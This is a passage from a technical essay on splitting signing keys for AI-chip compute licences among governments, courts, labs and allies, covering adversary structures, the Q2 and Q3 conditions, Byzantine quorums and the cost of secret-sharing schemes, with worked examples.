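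Active corruption includes lying about a share. In the earlier example of Shamir's scheme, where the secret was 7, the first and third holders had shares of 10 and 5. If the third holder submits 6 instead, the two points give a slope of 9 and a secret of 1. The first holder cannot tell from those two numbers that anything is wrong. A chip would reject a signature made with the wrong key, but the honest holders would still have to find out who lied.

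A holder may also go silent. Brazitikos and Zikas distinguish crashes, which are permanent, from omissions, in which the attacker drops some of the messages to or from a party that otherwise follows the protocol. If C doesn't receive an expected message from A, it is hard to tell whether A refused to send it or either side's connection failed.

Their protocol uses the adversary structure to settle some of these cases. The sender sends the message to everybody, and everybody forwards it to the receiver or reports that nothing came, so a party that is working properly is never silent. If C hears from neither A nor L, they cannot both be at fault, because no coalition on the list contains both. C must conclude that its own connection is failing, so it tells the others and drops out. If C hears from neither L nor S, both might be at fault, and C has to examine what A forwarded. Ansari leaves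 open what to do when a signatory for a compute key does not respond, and the protocol partly answers this. It could prevent the key holders from accusing an ally of defecting when the fault was in their own network.

If only the number of failures matters, perfectly secure computation among $n$ parties is possible when $3t_a+2t_p+t_f<n$, where $t_a$ parties are actively corrupt, $t_p$ leak and $t_f$ crash. Seven parties can therefore tolerate one of each. No such formula exists for general adversary structures. Beerliová-Trubíniová, Fitzi and colleagues (2008) needed two separate conditions on triples of sets in *MPC vs. SFE*, and Brazitikos and Zikas found that the threshold results for omissions do not carry over to general structures either.

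### Separate lists for safety and liveness

If a holder's share leaks, someone else can use it, which threatens safety, but the holder can still sign. A holder who stops responding threatens liveness but gives nobody else the power to authorize. Only a holder under an attacker's full control threatens both. Using a single list of coalitions assumed corrupt treats every failure as full control, which can make a workable design look impossible.

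Suppose L and C send their signatures over a commercial network, while A and S use a secure government network. Either network might fail. The designer wants compute to keep running during an outage but has no new suspicions about collusion. The safety list is still LS, SC and A, while the liveness list also includes LC and AS. The four-holder rule fails on the two new entries, but a rule allowing any two holders except LS and SC succeeds:

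| Silent holders | Remaining holders | Four-holder rule | Any pair except LS and SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS | AC | Can authorize | Can authorize |
| SC | AL | Can authorize | Can authorize |
| A | LSC | Can authorize | Can authorize |
| LC | AS | Cannot | Can authorize |
| AS | LC | Cannot | Can authorize |

The new rule is also safe, because none of LS, SC and A can authorize. No rule would work with a single list. Liveness would require that L and C can authorize when A and S are silent, but safety would forbid this because LC was on the list. However, under the new rule LC and AS can act separately and might give contradictory instructions. That is tolerable for a licence that either pair may grant, but not for a decision that everyone must treat as settled.

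*Optimal Sharding for Scalable Blockchains with Deconstructed SMR* (2024) makes the same separation with thresholds. It sets one limit on malicious nodes for safety and another for liveness, so a protocol can raise one limit by lowering the other. In an ordinary threshold scheme where any $k$ of $n$ holders can sign, safety holds with up to $k-1$ corrupt holders, and liveness holds with up to $n-k$ silent ones. These limits add up to $n-1$, so changing $k$ raises one and lowers the other by the same amount.

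*Basilic* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) covers three kinds of fault in one formula. Its protocols let $n$ parties reach agreement if $n>3t+d+2q$, where $t$ parties may do anything, $d$ are "deceitful" and threaten only safety, and $q$ are "benign" and threaten only termination. Four parties can therefore withstand either one party that might do anything or three that are deceitful. If those three were instead assumed capable of anything, the protocols would need at least ten parties.

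*Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) argues that even separate counts are too crude, and that designers should use each server's probability of failing. Systems of four and five servers both tolerate one fault by the usual count, but the five-server system is safer, because more servers have to agree, and slightly more likely to stall. The same objection applies to an adversary structure, in which a coalition is either corruptible or not. But while operators can measure how often servers fail, nobody has comparable figures for how often an executive captures a court.

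### Corruption that moves

An attacker may also choose targets as the attack proceeds. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) distinguishes a static adversary, who must choose whom to corrupt before the protocol starts, from a dynamic, or adaptive, one, who can choose more parties after each round. Hirt, Liu-Zhang and Maurer (2021), in *Adaptive Security of Multi-Party Protocols, Revisited*, warn that protocols proved secure only against static adversaries guarantee nothing against adaptive ones. Fitzi and colleagues require the set of parties an adaptive attacker has corrupted at any time to belong to the adversary structure. Under the list used here, an attacker who starts with S can add L or C but not both, while one who starts with A can corrupt no one else.

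A "mobile" adversary can give up control of one holder and corrupt another. *Distributing Trust on the Internet* (Cachin, 2004) describes attackers who eventually corrupt every server this way during a system's lifetime. Suppose an attacker copies A's share in March, loses access, and copies L's share in September. The list is correct throughout the year, because no more than one holder is corrupt at any time. But the attacker now has both shares, which together are enough to authorize. Silence doesn't accumulate like this, because a holder that was unreachable in March can sign again in September.

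The danger grows with the lifetime of the key, which could be long for AI chips. In Petrie's design, the chip's circuitry contains a fixed public key, so the matching private key has to stay secret for as long as the chips are in use. Periodically refreshing the shares makes old copies useless, but it does not help against a court that remains captured, because the court receives each new share.

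## When a rule can be both safe and live

A designer who has listed the corruptible sets can check whether a safe and live access structure exists before anyone negotiates over a particular one. This check is called the Q2 condition, and its proof takes a few lines. A stricter condition, Q3, applies if the holders must also avoid signing two contradictory decisions. The four-holder list satisfies Q2 but not Q3, and adding a fifth holder can make it satisfy both.

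### Two corruptible sets that include everyone

Suppose two corruptible sets, $X$ and $Y$, together include every holder. If the members of $Y$ refuse to sign, liveness requires that the remaining holders can authorize. But anyone outside $Y$ must be in $X$, so all the remaining holders belong to $X$. If they can authorize then so can $X$, since adding holders never removes permission, and safety forbids this. With $P$ as the set of all holders, a rule can therefore be safe and live only if

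$$X\cup Y\neq P \quad\text{for all corruptible sets } X \text{ and } Y.$$

This condition is Q2, and it is also sufficient for a rule that is both safe and live to exist. One such rule lets a coalition authorize if it contains every holder outside some corruptible set. The rule is live because, whichever corruptible set refuses, the holders outside it can sign. If the rule were unsafe, some corruptible set $X$ could authorize, so $X$ would contain every holder outside some corruptible set $Y$. Every holder would then be in $X$ or $Y$, contrary to Q2.

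The list for the four holders was LS, SC and A. LS and SC together leave out A, LS and A leave out C, and SC and A leave out L, so Q2 holds. The complements are AC, AL and LSC, which are the minimal authorized sets of the four-holder rule. The rule therefore follows from the three suspicions, without further judgement about who should be able to authorize.

It is also the strictest live rule, since every live rule must authorize those three coalitions. AS and LC are neither corruptible nor authorized. Beaver and Wool, in *Quorum-Based Secure Multi-party Computation*, call coalitions that may learn a secret "good" and those that must not "bad", and allow for some that are neither. A designer could authorize AS, LC, both or neither, and all four resulting rules are safe and live. If the designer authorizes LC but not AS, any two of A, L and C can authorize, and S becomes a dummy.

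When any $t$ of $n$ holders might be corrupt, Q2 becomes $2t<n$, so a majority of holders must be honest. A list of coalitions is more flexible. Beaver and Wool point out that their protocols can tolerate some dishonest majorities, but only if they fail to tolerate certain dishonest minorities. For example, the designer could add LSC to the list by removing A.

Q2 extends to separate lists for safety and liveness. A safe and live rule exists exactly when no set on the safety list, combined with a set on the liveness list, includes everyone. The proof is the same, with $X$ taken from the safety list and $Y$ from the liveness list. In the earlier example of network outages, LC and AS together include all four holders, but this does not violate the condition because neither is on the safety list.

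### When a corrupt holder signs twice

Safety, as defined so far, stops corrupt holders from authorizing compute by themselves, but they can still help two honest holders authorize contradictory things.

Suppose the four holders also sign changes to the rules that chips enforce. A is corrupt, and proposes a stricter limit on training runs to L and a looser one to C. L is honest and signs the stricter limit. C is also honest but has not yet heard from L, so it signs the looser one. AL and AC are both authorized, so both limits are valid even though they contradict each other. This happens with only one corrupt holder, and the designer's list includes that case.

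A could use the same trick to exceed a quota. If the holders have agreed to license at most 100 units of compute a year, A can approve 60 units with L and another 60 with C. *Secret Quorums* (2024) describes the equivalent problem in cryptocurrencies, where a dishonest client tries to spend more than its balance through two transactions. The remedy is to require approval for each transaction from a group large enough that any two such groups share an honest member, who will refuse to approve both.

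Malkhi and Reiter made this idea precise with Byzantine quorum systems. A Byzantine fault is one in which a participant may do anything, including telling different people different things. A quorum is a coalition whose agreement is enough for a holder to treat a decision as settled. For signed data, the quorums must satisfy two conditions for every corruptible set $F$:

$$\text{Consistency:}\quad Q_1\cap Q_2\not\subseteq F\quad\text{for any two quorums } Q_1 \text{ and } Q_2.$$

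$$\text{Availability:}\quad Q\cap F=\varnothing\quad\text{for at least one quorum } Q.$$

Consistency means that any two quorums share an honest member, whichever corruptible set is actually corrupt. If honest holders record what they sign and never sign a contradiction, two conflicting decisions cannot both get a quorum. Availability is another name for liveness. *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) still uses this definition.

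Quorums with both properties exist exactly when the corruptible sets satisfy Q3:

$$F_1\cup F_2\cup F_3\neq P \quad\text{for all corruptible sets } F_1, F_2 \text{ and } F_3.$$

To see that Q3 is necessary, suppose that three corruptible sets $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ together include everyone. Availability provides a quorum $Q_1$ with no members in $F_1$ and a quorum $Q_2$ with none in $F_2$. Any holder in both quorums is outside $F_1$ and $F_2$, and so is in $F_3$. The whole overlap therefore lies inside a corruptible set, and consistency fails.

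For the converse, the complements of the corruptible sets can serve as the quorums. They are available by construction. If the overlap of the complements of $F_1$ and $F_2$ were inside some corruptible set $F_3$, every holder would be in at least one of the three sets, which Q3 rules out.

L went ahead without S and C because they might have been corrupt and might never have replied. C went ahead without L and S for the same reason. In fact L, S and C were honest and merely slow, and the corrupt holder was A, the only member the two coalitions shared. LS, SC and A together include all four holders, so Q3 fails, and no other choice of quorums would fix this design. Requiring all four signatures would prevent contradictions, but then any holder could stop everything by refusing to sign.

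Malkhi and Reiter state the Q3 result without proof, after proving a similar one for unsigned data, which requires that no four corruptible sets together include everyone. Without signatures, a corrupt member can invent a decision, so the honest part of the overlap must not fit inside any corruptible set. Signatures prevent this, but a corrupt member can still hide a genuine decision, such as the withdrawal of a stolen key, from holders who haven't seen it, so the overlap needs an honest member to pass it on.

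### Adding Ally Two

Suppose a second allied state, Ally Two (B), joins. The designer thinks either ally might defect but they will not defect together. The corruptible sets are now LS, SC, A and B, but not AB.

Q3 holds. L belongs only to LS, C only to SC, A only to A and B only to B, so any three of the four sets leave somebody out. The complements are the quorums:

| Corruptible set | Quorum without it |
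|---|---|
| LS | ABC |
| SC | ABL |
| A | BLSC |
| B | ALSC |

This is the five-holder rule. A and B may authorize with L or C, and L, S and C may authorize with either ally. Four quorums make six pairs, and their overlaps are easy to check:

| Two quorums | Members in common |
|---|---|
| ABL and ABC | AB |
| ABL and ALSC | AL |
| ABL and BLSC | BL |
| ABC and ALSC | AC |
| ABC and BLSC | BC |
| ALSC and BLSC | LSC |

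None of these overlaps fits inside LS, SC, A or B. If A again proposes one rule to L and another to C, it needs B's signature on both. B is honest whenever A is corrupt, so it will refuse to sign the second. The overlap in the first row also shows that safety depends on leaving out AB. If the two allies colluded, they could sign one decision with L and a contradictory one with C.

A threshold would need seven holders to tolerate two corrupt ones, because Q3 becomes $n>3f$ when any $f$ of $n$ holders might be corrupt. Malkhi and Reiter's formula for the size of a quorum, $\lceil (n+f+1)/2\rceil$, then gives five of the seven. With five holders, a threshold can tolerate only one corrupt holder and needs four signatures. The five-holder rule needs only three signatures in two cases, and tolerates two corrupt holders if they are L and S or S and C, but not the other eight pairs.

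*Asymmetric Distributed Trust* notes that the complements are not always the smallest quorums that work. Here S could be dropped from both of the larger quorums, leaving ABL, ABC, ALC and BLC, which is "any three of A, B, L and C". That rule is also consistent and available, and it makes S a dummy again. Besides being diplomatic, keeping S helps if the designer was wrong to think that L and C would not collude. With the smaller quorums, L and C could sign one decision with A and a contradictory one with B. The five-holder rule would require S to sign both decisions as well, and S would refuse the second.

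Software can handle rules like this one. Until recently, practical agreement protocols used only thresholds. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* reports the first implementation with arbitrary quorums, an adaptation of the HotStuff protocol. Users write the rule as a formula of nested thresholds. In tests with up to 40 machines, checking these formulas caused no significant slowdown. The five-holder rule has four quorums, but one of the rules in the paper had 792 among sixteen parties, far too many to list by hand.

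### Single licences, shared quotas and rule changes

Q2 is enough for a single yes-or-no licence. If A and L sign a licence for a chip and A and C later sign the same licence, the two approvals don't conflict. A holder refuses by withholding its share, so no signed refusal can contradict the licence. The four-holder rule is therefore enough to approve one training run, as long as the approval doesn't depend on what else the holders have approved.

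Quotas and rule changes do depend on that. They require Q3 if the network is asynchronous, meaning messages may take any length of time to arrive. A holder then cannot tell whether another holder is slow or refusing to answer. If it waits for everyone, a corrupt holder can stall it forever, but if it acts before hearing from everyone, it may miss a conflicting decision.

When messages always arrive within a known time, Q2 can be enough even for these decisions. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) describes a protocol that uses this time limit to tolerate faults in just under half of the participants, compared with just under a third for protocols without one. Participants pass on what they receive and treat a decision as settled only if nobody sees a conflict for twice the maximum delay.

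A simplified version would work for the four holders. Suppose every message arrives within a day. When L receives a proposal from A, L forwards it to everybody and waits two days before signing. C does the same with any proposal it receives. If C receives a conflicting proposal from A less than a day after L received the first one, C's copy reaches L before L signs. If C receives it later, L's copy has already reached C, so C refuses to sign the conflicting one. A's two contradictory signatures prove that A is corrupt. Since A is on the list only by itself, L, S and C must all be honest, and they can settle the matter without A.

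This adds little burden if the decision can wait two days, but the guarantee disappears if a message takes three. An attacker who wants two conflicting rules has a reason to delay the messages between L and C, and communications between governments are least dependable when they are in a crisis with each other. For a quota that labs draw on every day, or a rule change that chips cannot easily reverse, adding the fifth holder seems safer than relying on prompt delivery.

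Q3 also has a version for separate lists, which requires that two sets from the liveness list and one from the safety list never together include everyone. Malkhi and colleagues apply the same separation to counts. Their "alive-but-corrupt" participants attack safety but otherwise help keep the system running. One of their examples tolerates arbitrary behaviour from a fifth of the participants and attacks on safety alone from another three tenths, so half of them could be corrupt. They argue that an attacker can profit from spending the same money twice but usually gains nothing by halting the service. That argument is weaker for compute, since a government might gain a lot by halting a rival's data centers.

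### Joint computation

Q2 and Q3 also determine when the holders can compute jointly while keeping their inputs private, the problem Hirt and Maurer studied. Their results assume private channels between every pair of holders and an attacker with unlimited computing power. If corrupt holders only leak what they know, the holders can compute every function with perfect security if and only if the adversary structure satisfies Q2. If corrupt holders may do anything, the condition is Q3.

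Beaver and Wool explain why Q2 is necessary in the passive case. Suppose two corruptible sets together include everyone, and treat each set as a single person. A secure protocol would let these two people compute the AND of two private bits without revealing anything else, which cryptographers had already proved impossible unless computing power is limited. Beaver and Wool then construct a protocol to show that Q2 is also sufficient. It is simpler than Hirt and Maurer's protocol and sends far fewer messages when there are many quorums.

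Hirt and Maurer also showed that Q2 is enough against players who may do anything, if there is a broadcast channel and the players accept a negligible probability of error. A broadcast channel delivers the same message to everyone, so a corrupt player can't tell L one thing and C another. Smith and Stiglic later gave a more efficient protocol for this case in *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q² adversary structures*. Without such a channel, the players have to simulate one by exchanging messages. According to *Efficient Byzantine agreement secure against general adversaries* (Fitzi and Maurer, 1998), Q3 is necessary and sufficient for that. Governments could try to use a public register as a broadcast channel, but they would have to trust whoever runs it to show everyone the same entries.

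*Span Programs and General Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Cramer, Damgård and Maurer, 1997) gave a new proof that Q2 is enough in the cryptographic model, where the attacker has limited computing power and cannot solve certain hard problems. This result holds even if corrupt players may do anything, provided the attacker chooses whom to corrupt before the protocol begins. The paper also proved independently that, against an attacker with unlimited computing power, Q2 is enough if corrupt players only leak information, and Q3 is enough if they may do anything. *General Secure Multi-party Computation from any Linear Secret-Sharing Scheme* (2000), by the same authors, builds the protocols from any linear secret-sharing scheme (one whose shares are linear combinations of the secret and random values) with a suitable adversary structure.

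If corrupt players only leak, the cryptographic model needs no condition on coalitions at all. Smith and Stiglic attribute this to earlier work by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson. The conditions are then:

| Model | Corrupt players only leak | Corrupt players may do anything |
|---|---|---|
| Private channels, unlimited attacker, no errors | Q2 | Q3 |
| The same with broadcast and a negligible chance of error | Q2 | Q2 |
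| Attacker with limited computing power | None | Q2 |

All of these results assume that messages arrive on time. *Compact Adversary Structures* (Hirt, 2016) gives a still stricter condition, Q4, for perfect security over an asynchronous network. Under Q4, no four corruptible sets may together include everyone. The five-holder list fails this condition, since LS, SC, A and B together include all five holders. This failure matters less than it might seem, because perfect security means security against attackers with unlimited computing power, who could forge the licences anyway.

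Cramer and colleagues also describe a case resembling two rival alliances, in which the players form two equal groups that are friendly internally and suspicious of each other. With twenty players in each group, up to eighteen from one group might be corrupt, or up to three in total if both groups are involved. Q3 holds because three possible corrupt sets, even one large set from each group and a mixed set, cover at most $18+18+3=39$ of the forty players. A threshold could tolerate only thirteen corrupt players, and Cramer and colleagues report that no weighted threshold works either.

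### When no rule works

Suppose the designer of the five-holder scheme becomes more pessimistic. An executive that captures the court might also coerce the lab, so the designer adds LSC to the list. The two allies have a defence treaty with each other and might act as a bloc, so the designer adds AB as well.

Together these sets include everyone, so Q2 fails, and no rule can be both safe and live. If the allies refuse to sign, liveness requires that L, S and C can authorize without them, but safety requires that they cannot. The same conflict arises if the domestic institutions refuse. Weighted votes, compartments and better cryptography don't help, because the proof of Q2 assumes only that adding holders never removes permission.

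Suppose we add a sixth holder, N, perhaps an international body, that might be corrupt but would not collude with either bloc. The corruptible sets are then LSC, AB and N. No two of them include all six holders, so Q2 holds again. Their complements give a simple rule, in which any two of the domestic bloc, the allied bloc and N may authorize. For a bloc to count, every member must sign, a demanding requirement that comes from assuming the whole bloc might be corrupt.

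Q3 still fails because the three sets together include every holder. A corrupt N could sign one decision with the domestic bloc and a contradictory one with the allies. Restoring Q3 requires a seventh holder, independent of N and both blocs, and a rule that three of the four groups must sign. Malkhi and Reiter give a similar example, in which servers form clusters, at most one cluster is faulty at a time, and each cluster counts as one unit. It may be hard to find two institutions that both blocs would accept as independent.

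### Keeping compute off by default

If nobody can find such holders, the designer has to either trust one of the blocs to authorize compute alone, which gives up some safety, or keep the chips off whenever the holders cannot agree, which gives up some liveness. Engineers call the second design fail-closed.

*Asymmetric Distributed Trust* remarks that achieving only safety or only liveness is trivial. This is true for a single licence, where requiring every signature is safe as long as one holder is honest. The five holders don't need to require every signature, because their rule is already safe against the new suspicions. Neither LSC nor AB can authorize alone. The rule gives up liveness in the worst cases, when a whole bloc refuses, but it still works in milder ones, when L and S refuse, S and C refuse, or one ally refuses.

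Rule changes need more care because two quorums of the five-holder rule share only A and B, and another two share only L, S and C, so either bloc could now produce contradictory decisions. One solution is to require both allies and any two of L, S and C. Any two of these quorums share both allies and at least one domestic holder, so neither bloc contains the whole overlap. This gives each ally a veto over rule changes, which is tolerable if the existing rules stay in force until the holders agree on new ones. If the existing rules expire, an ally could block all compute by vetoing their replacement.

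The main drawback of failing closed is that groups can use refusal as leverage. *The Sum of Its Parts* (2020), a study of quorum systems in which participants choose whom to trust, points out that a coalition able to block every quorum can also block selectively, which amounts to censorship. The two allies could approve every licence except those for one lab, or for data centers in one country, and withhold those until they won concessions. The domestic bloc could do the same to the allies' companies. Both could do so without forging anything or breaking a rule.

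As with the four holders, refusal does far less harm when a licence covers one training run than when it covers services already in use. The holders could therefore use different rules for the two kinds of licence. Malkhi and colleagues suggest that a client might similarly guard against more corrupt participants in a million-dollar transaction than in a five-dollar one. New training runs could keep the five-holder rule and fail closed. For existing services, the designer could take LSC off the safety list and let L, S and C renew licences without an ally. A and B could still renew them with L or C, but the allies could no longer switch off those services by refusing.

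A government that had captured the lab and the court could also keep those services running against the allies' wishes, including any it was using to hold on to power. And the arrangement requires chips that can enforce the difference between serving a model and training a new one, because otherwise L, S and C could use licences meant for existing services to start a training run.

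## Building the shares, and what they cost

A treaty rule has no effect until someone turns it into key shares. Shamir's scheme does this for thresholds, but the four-holder and five-holder rules are not thresholds. Cryptographers have known since 1987 how to build shares for any access structure. They took much longer to work out how much secret data each holder must store, and settled the worst case for the most widely used kind of scheme only in August 2026.

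### Perfect secrecy

Let $K$ be the signing key, which a dealer picks at random and splits into shares. A scheme is perfect for an access structure $\Gamma$ if the shares of every authorized coalition determine $K$, and the shares of every unauthorized coalition have the same probability distribution whatever $K$ is. The second condition means that an unauthorized coalition learns nothing about $K$ from its shares, even with unlimited computing power.

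Capocelli, De Santis and colleagues (1993), in *On the Size of Shares for Secret Sharing Schemes*, write both requirements in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If $H(K)$ is the uncertainty about the key and $H(K\mid X)$ is what remains for someone who has the shares of coalition $X$, then

$$H(K\mid X)=0 \ \text{ if } X\in\Gamma,\qquad H(K\mid X)=H(K)\ \text{ if } X\notin\Gamma .$$

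For a random 256-bit key, $H(K)$ is 256. Ramp schemes relax the second requirement and let some coalitions learn part of the secret, which allows smaller shares. They are a poor choice for a signing key, because a coalition that learned 200 of the 256 bits could find the rest by trying $2^{56}$ possibilities, which a government could easily do.

### One piece for each excluded coalition

Ito, Saito and Nishizeki published the first general method in 1987. The dealer writes the key as a sum of random pieces, one for each maximal unauthorized set, and gives each piece to everyone outside the corresponding set.

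The maximal unauthorized sets of the four-holder rule are LS, LC, SC and AS, so there are four pieces. Take the key to be 7 and work modulo 11, as in the earlier example of Shamir's scheme. The dealer picks the first three pieces at random and chooses the last so that the total is right:

| Piece | Value | Holders who don't get it | Holders who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_{LS}$ | 4 | L, S | A, C |
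| $r_{LC}$ | 9 | L, C | A, S |
| $r_{SC}$ | 2 | S, C | A, L |
| $r_{AS}$ | 3 | A, S | L, C |

The values add up to 18, which is 7 modulo 11. A holds three pieces, L and C hold two each, and S holds one.

A and L may authorize, and together they have all four pieces. L and S, who may not authorize, have the pieces 9, 2 and 3 but lack $r_{LS}$. Each of the eleven possible keys corresponds to exactly one value of the missing piece, and all eleven values are equally likely, so L and S learn nothing about the key from their pieces.

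The same reasoning works for any access structure. A coalition lacks a piece exactly when all its members belong to the maximal unauthorized set that the piece was withheld from, and a coalition is unauthorized exactly when all its members belong to at least one such set.

### Following the formula

Benaloh and Leichter's method starts with the rule written as a formula. To share a value across an OR, the dealer passes the same value to every branch. To share it across an AND, the dealer splits it into random numbers that add up to it and passes one to each branch. When a branch is a single letter, the holder it stands for receives the number.

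The shorter of the two formulas for the four-holder rule was $A(L \text{ or } C)$ or $LSC$. The key 7 goes to both sides of the main OR. On the left, the dealer splits it into 5 for A and 2 for "L or C", so L and C both receive the 2. On the right, the dealer splits it into 1 for L, 10 for S and 7 for C, which add to 18. A holds 5, L holds 2 and 1, C holds 2 and 7, and S holds 10. That makes six pieces, compared with eight under the 1987 method.

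A and C recover the key by adding 5 and 2. L and C are unauthorized, and from the three different numbers they hold, they can work out only that A's piece is $K-2$ and S's piece is $K-8$. They have neither piece, and every possible key matches exactly one pair of values for those pieces.

Each letter in the formula adds one piece to the total held, so the total depends on how the designer writes the rule. Expanding the formula to AL or AC or LSC raises the total to seven. The longer formula, $(L \text{ or } C)(A \text{ or } C)(A \text{ or } S)(A \text{ or } L)$, raises it to eight and gives the 1987 scheme, with one bracket for each distinct piece.

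The difference grows with the number of holders. Under the five-holder rule, every group of three is a maximal unauthorized set except ABL and ABC, which are authorized. The 1987 method therefore creates eight pieces and gives each to two holders, so it hands out sixteen in total. The formula $AB(L \text{ or } C)$ or $LSC(A \text{ or } B)$ requires handing out only nine.

### Shares as a matrix

Both methods are linear, so a matrix can describe each one. Each row belongs to a holder and lists the multiples of the key and of each random number that add up to one piece. Karchmer and Wigderson introduced this kind of matrix as a model of computation called the monotone span program, and Cramer and colleagues used it as the basis for new linear schemes. Monotone span programs correspond to linear schemes, as Beimel, Gál and Paterson (1994) note in *Lower Bounds for Monotone Span Programs*, and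 the number of rows is the total number of pieces.

A matrix can be cheaper than any formula. For the four-holder rule, five rows and two random numbers, $r_1$ and $r_2$, are enough:

| Holder | $K$ | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | $K-r_1$ |
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 | $K-r_2$ |
| L | 0 | 1 | 0 | $r_1$ |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | $r_2$ |
| S | 1 | 1 | −2 | $K+r_1-2r_2$ |

A coalition can recover the key if it can combine its rows to get $(1,0,0)$, which stands for the key with no random numbers added. A and L do this by adding the first row to the third, and A and C by adding the second to the fourth. L, S and C take S's row, subtract L's row and add twice C's row.

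A and S cannot recover the key together. S's row is twice A's second row minus A's first, so A can already compute S's piece. Adding 1 to each of $K$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ leaves A's pieces, $K-r_1$ and $K-r_2$, unchanged. S's piece also stays the same, because $1+1-2=0$. Their pieces therefore fit every possible key equally well, and A and S learn nothing about the key.

A shift like this exists for every unauthorized coalition. By linear algebra, if a coalition's rows don't combine to give $(1,0,0)$, then some shift that changes the key leaves all of that coalition's pieces unchanged. For L and C, the shift changes only the key, since neither of their pieces contains it.

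### Why somebody needs a larger share

In Shamir's scheme, every share is the same size as the key. Cryptographers call such schemes ideal, because no perfect scheme can have smaller shares. For example, L cannot rule out any key using only its own share, and each possible key requires a different value of A's share. A's share must therefore have at least as many possible values as the key. The same argument applies to every holder except a dummy, who needs no share.

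The matrix scheme is not ideal, because A holds two pieces instead of one, and no other scheme for this access structure could be ideal either. Brickell and Davenport proved that the access structure of an ideal scheme always comes from a matroid, which is an abstract version of linear dependence among vectors. Farràs (2020), in *Secret Sharing Schemes for Ports of Matroids of Rank 3*, states the theorem in terms of circuits. A circuit is a dependent set that becomes independent if any member is removed. The theorem treats the key $K$ as an element alongside the holders, and the circuits that contain $K$ are exactly the minimal authorized sets with $K$ added.

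For the four-holder rule those circuits would be KAL, KAC and KLSC. Matroids also obey an elimination rule. If two circuits share an element $x$, and $y$ belongs to the first but not to the second, then some circuit inside their union contains $y$ but not $x$. Two uses of this rule give a contradiction:

1. KAL and KAC share K, and only KAL contains L. So some circuit inside ALC contains L. It cannot be L, AL or LC, because these are proper parts of KAL or KLSC and therefore independent. It must be ALC itself.
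2. KAL and ALC share A, and only KAL contains K. So some circuit inside KLC contains K, which means that L and C, or one of them, can authorize. Under the four-holder rule they can't.

If everyone held a single element, L and C could work out A's share from their own and then authorize without A. The five-holder rule has no ideal scheme either, because if A published its share, the other four would be left with the four-holder rule, with B taking A's place.

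(Passing the matroid test is not enough to guarantee an ideal scheme. Farràs notes that some access structures come from matroids and still don't have one.)

Capocelli and colleagues showed how large the penalty is. They were the first to prove that some access structures keep the largest share a fixed proportion above the size of the key, and one of their remarks covers the four-holder rule exactly. In the proof, each letter stands for that holder's share:

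$$\begin{aligned}
H(K)&\le H(C\mid LS)\le H(C\mid L)=H(C\mid LK)\\
&\le H(A\mid LK)+H(C\mid AK)\\
&=\bigl(H(A\mid L)-H(K)\bigr)+\bigl(H(C\mid A)-H(K)\bigr)\\
&\le H(AC)-2H(K).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because L and S need C's share to find the key, so that share is at least as uncertain to them as the key. It is no less uncertain to L alone, and learning the key would not help L guess it, since L and C together know nothing about the key. The second line replaces the uncertainty about C's share with the uncertainty about A's and C's shares together, which cannot be smaller. The third line follows because A's share would give L the key and C's share would give A the key, so in both cases learning the key removes exactly $H(K)$ of the uncertainty about the missing share. The last line drops L's share, which can only increase the uncertainty about A's, and adds the two terms.

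So $H(AC)\ge 3H(K)$, which means A and C together must hold at least three keys' worth of data, and one of them must hold at least one and a half. The matrix scheme gives A and C exactly three. Its total of five is the minimum, because L and S each need at least one.

The largest share can be smaller than A's two pieces if the dealer cuts the key into halves and shares one half using the matrix and the other using Benaloh and Leichter's formula. A then has $2+1=3$ half-sized pieces, L and C have $1+2=3$ each, and S has two. For a 256-bit key that is 384 bits for each of the first three and 256 for S, which matches the lower bound. Capocelli and colleagues used the same method for a closely related rule, giving the extra piece to a different holder in each half.

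Four rules are safe and live for the suspicions LS, SC and A. Shamir's scheme is ideal for one of them, "any two of A, L and C", but that rule makes S, the executive, a dummy. The bound of one and a half applies to each of the other three. Giving the executive any real say therefore requires some other holder to store an extra 128 bits, which is too small a burden to justify leaving the executive out.

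### What the hardest rules cost

The 1987 method becomes wasteful very quickly as the number of holders grows. If any 11 of 20 holders may authorize, every group of ten is a maximal unauthorized set. The method creates one piece for each of these groups, 184,756 in all, and each holder receives the 92,378 pieces for groups it isn't in. With a 256-bit key, that is about 3 megabytes per holder. Shamir's scheme enforces the same rule with one 32-byte element per holder.

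(One element is enough because a 256-bit key leaves plenty of room for twenty different points on the polynomial. For a one-bit secret it would not be. Li (2022), in *Secret Sharing on Superconcentrator*, cites a proof by Bogdanov, Guo and Komargodski that shares must then grow with the logarithm of the threshold.)

Shamir's scheme exploits the very short description of a threshold. A rule with no pattern has no such description, and researchers compare schemes by the share size they need for the worst such rule. If that size grows roughly as $2^{cn}$ for $n$ holders, then $c$ is the scheme's exponent. The 1987 method has an exponent of 1. Nobody improved on that until 2018, when Liu and Vaikuntanathan reached 0.999 with a linear scheme and 0.994 without requiring linearity. By 2025 the best linear exponent was 0.7563.

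Nir (2026), in *Resolving the Complexity of Linear Secret Sharing*, brought it down to exactly one half, using a construction found with help from the AI models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Every rule for $n$ holders has a linear scheme in which nobody stores more than

$$2^{\lceil n/2\rceil-1}+1$$

field elements, where a field element is a number of the kind used above, such as a number modulo 11 or modulo a 256-bit prime.

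The construction divides the holders into two sides. For every subset $T$ of the "disclosure" side, including the empty one, the dealer picks a random pad $\omega_T$ and gives it to everyone on that side who is not in $T$. For every subset $U$ of the "masking" side, the dealer computes a masked copy of the key,

$$m_U = K+\text{the sum of all pads } \omega_T \text{ for which } U\cup T \text{ is unauthorized},$$

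and splits it into random summands among the members of $U$, so that all of them must cooperate to read it. The copy for the empty $U$ goes to everyone on the disclosure side.

For the four-holder rule, put A and L on the masking side and S and C on the disclosure side. Both S and C get $\omega_\varnothing$, only C gets $\omega_S$, only S gets $\omega_C$, and nobody gets $\omega_{SC}$. The masked copies are:

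| Who can read it | Masked copy of the key |
|---|---|
| S or C | $K+\omega_\varnothing+\omega_S+\omega_C+\omega_{SC}$ |
| A | $K+\omega_\varnothing+\omega_S$ |
| L | $K+\omega_\varnothing+\omega_S+\omega_C$ |
| A and L together | $K$ |

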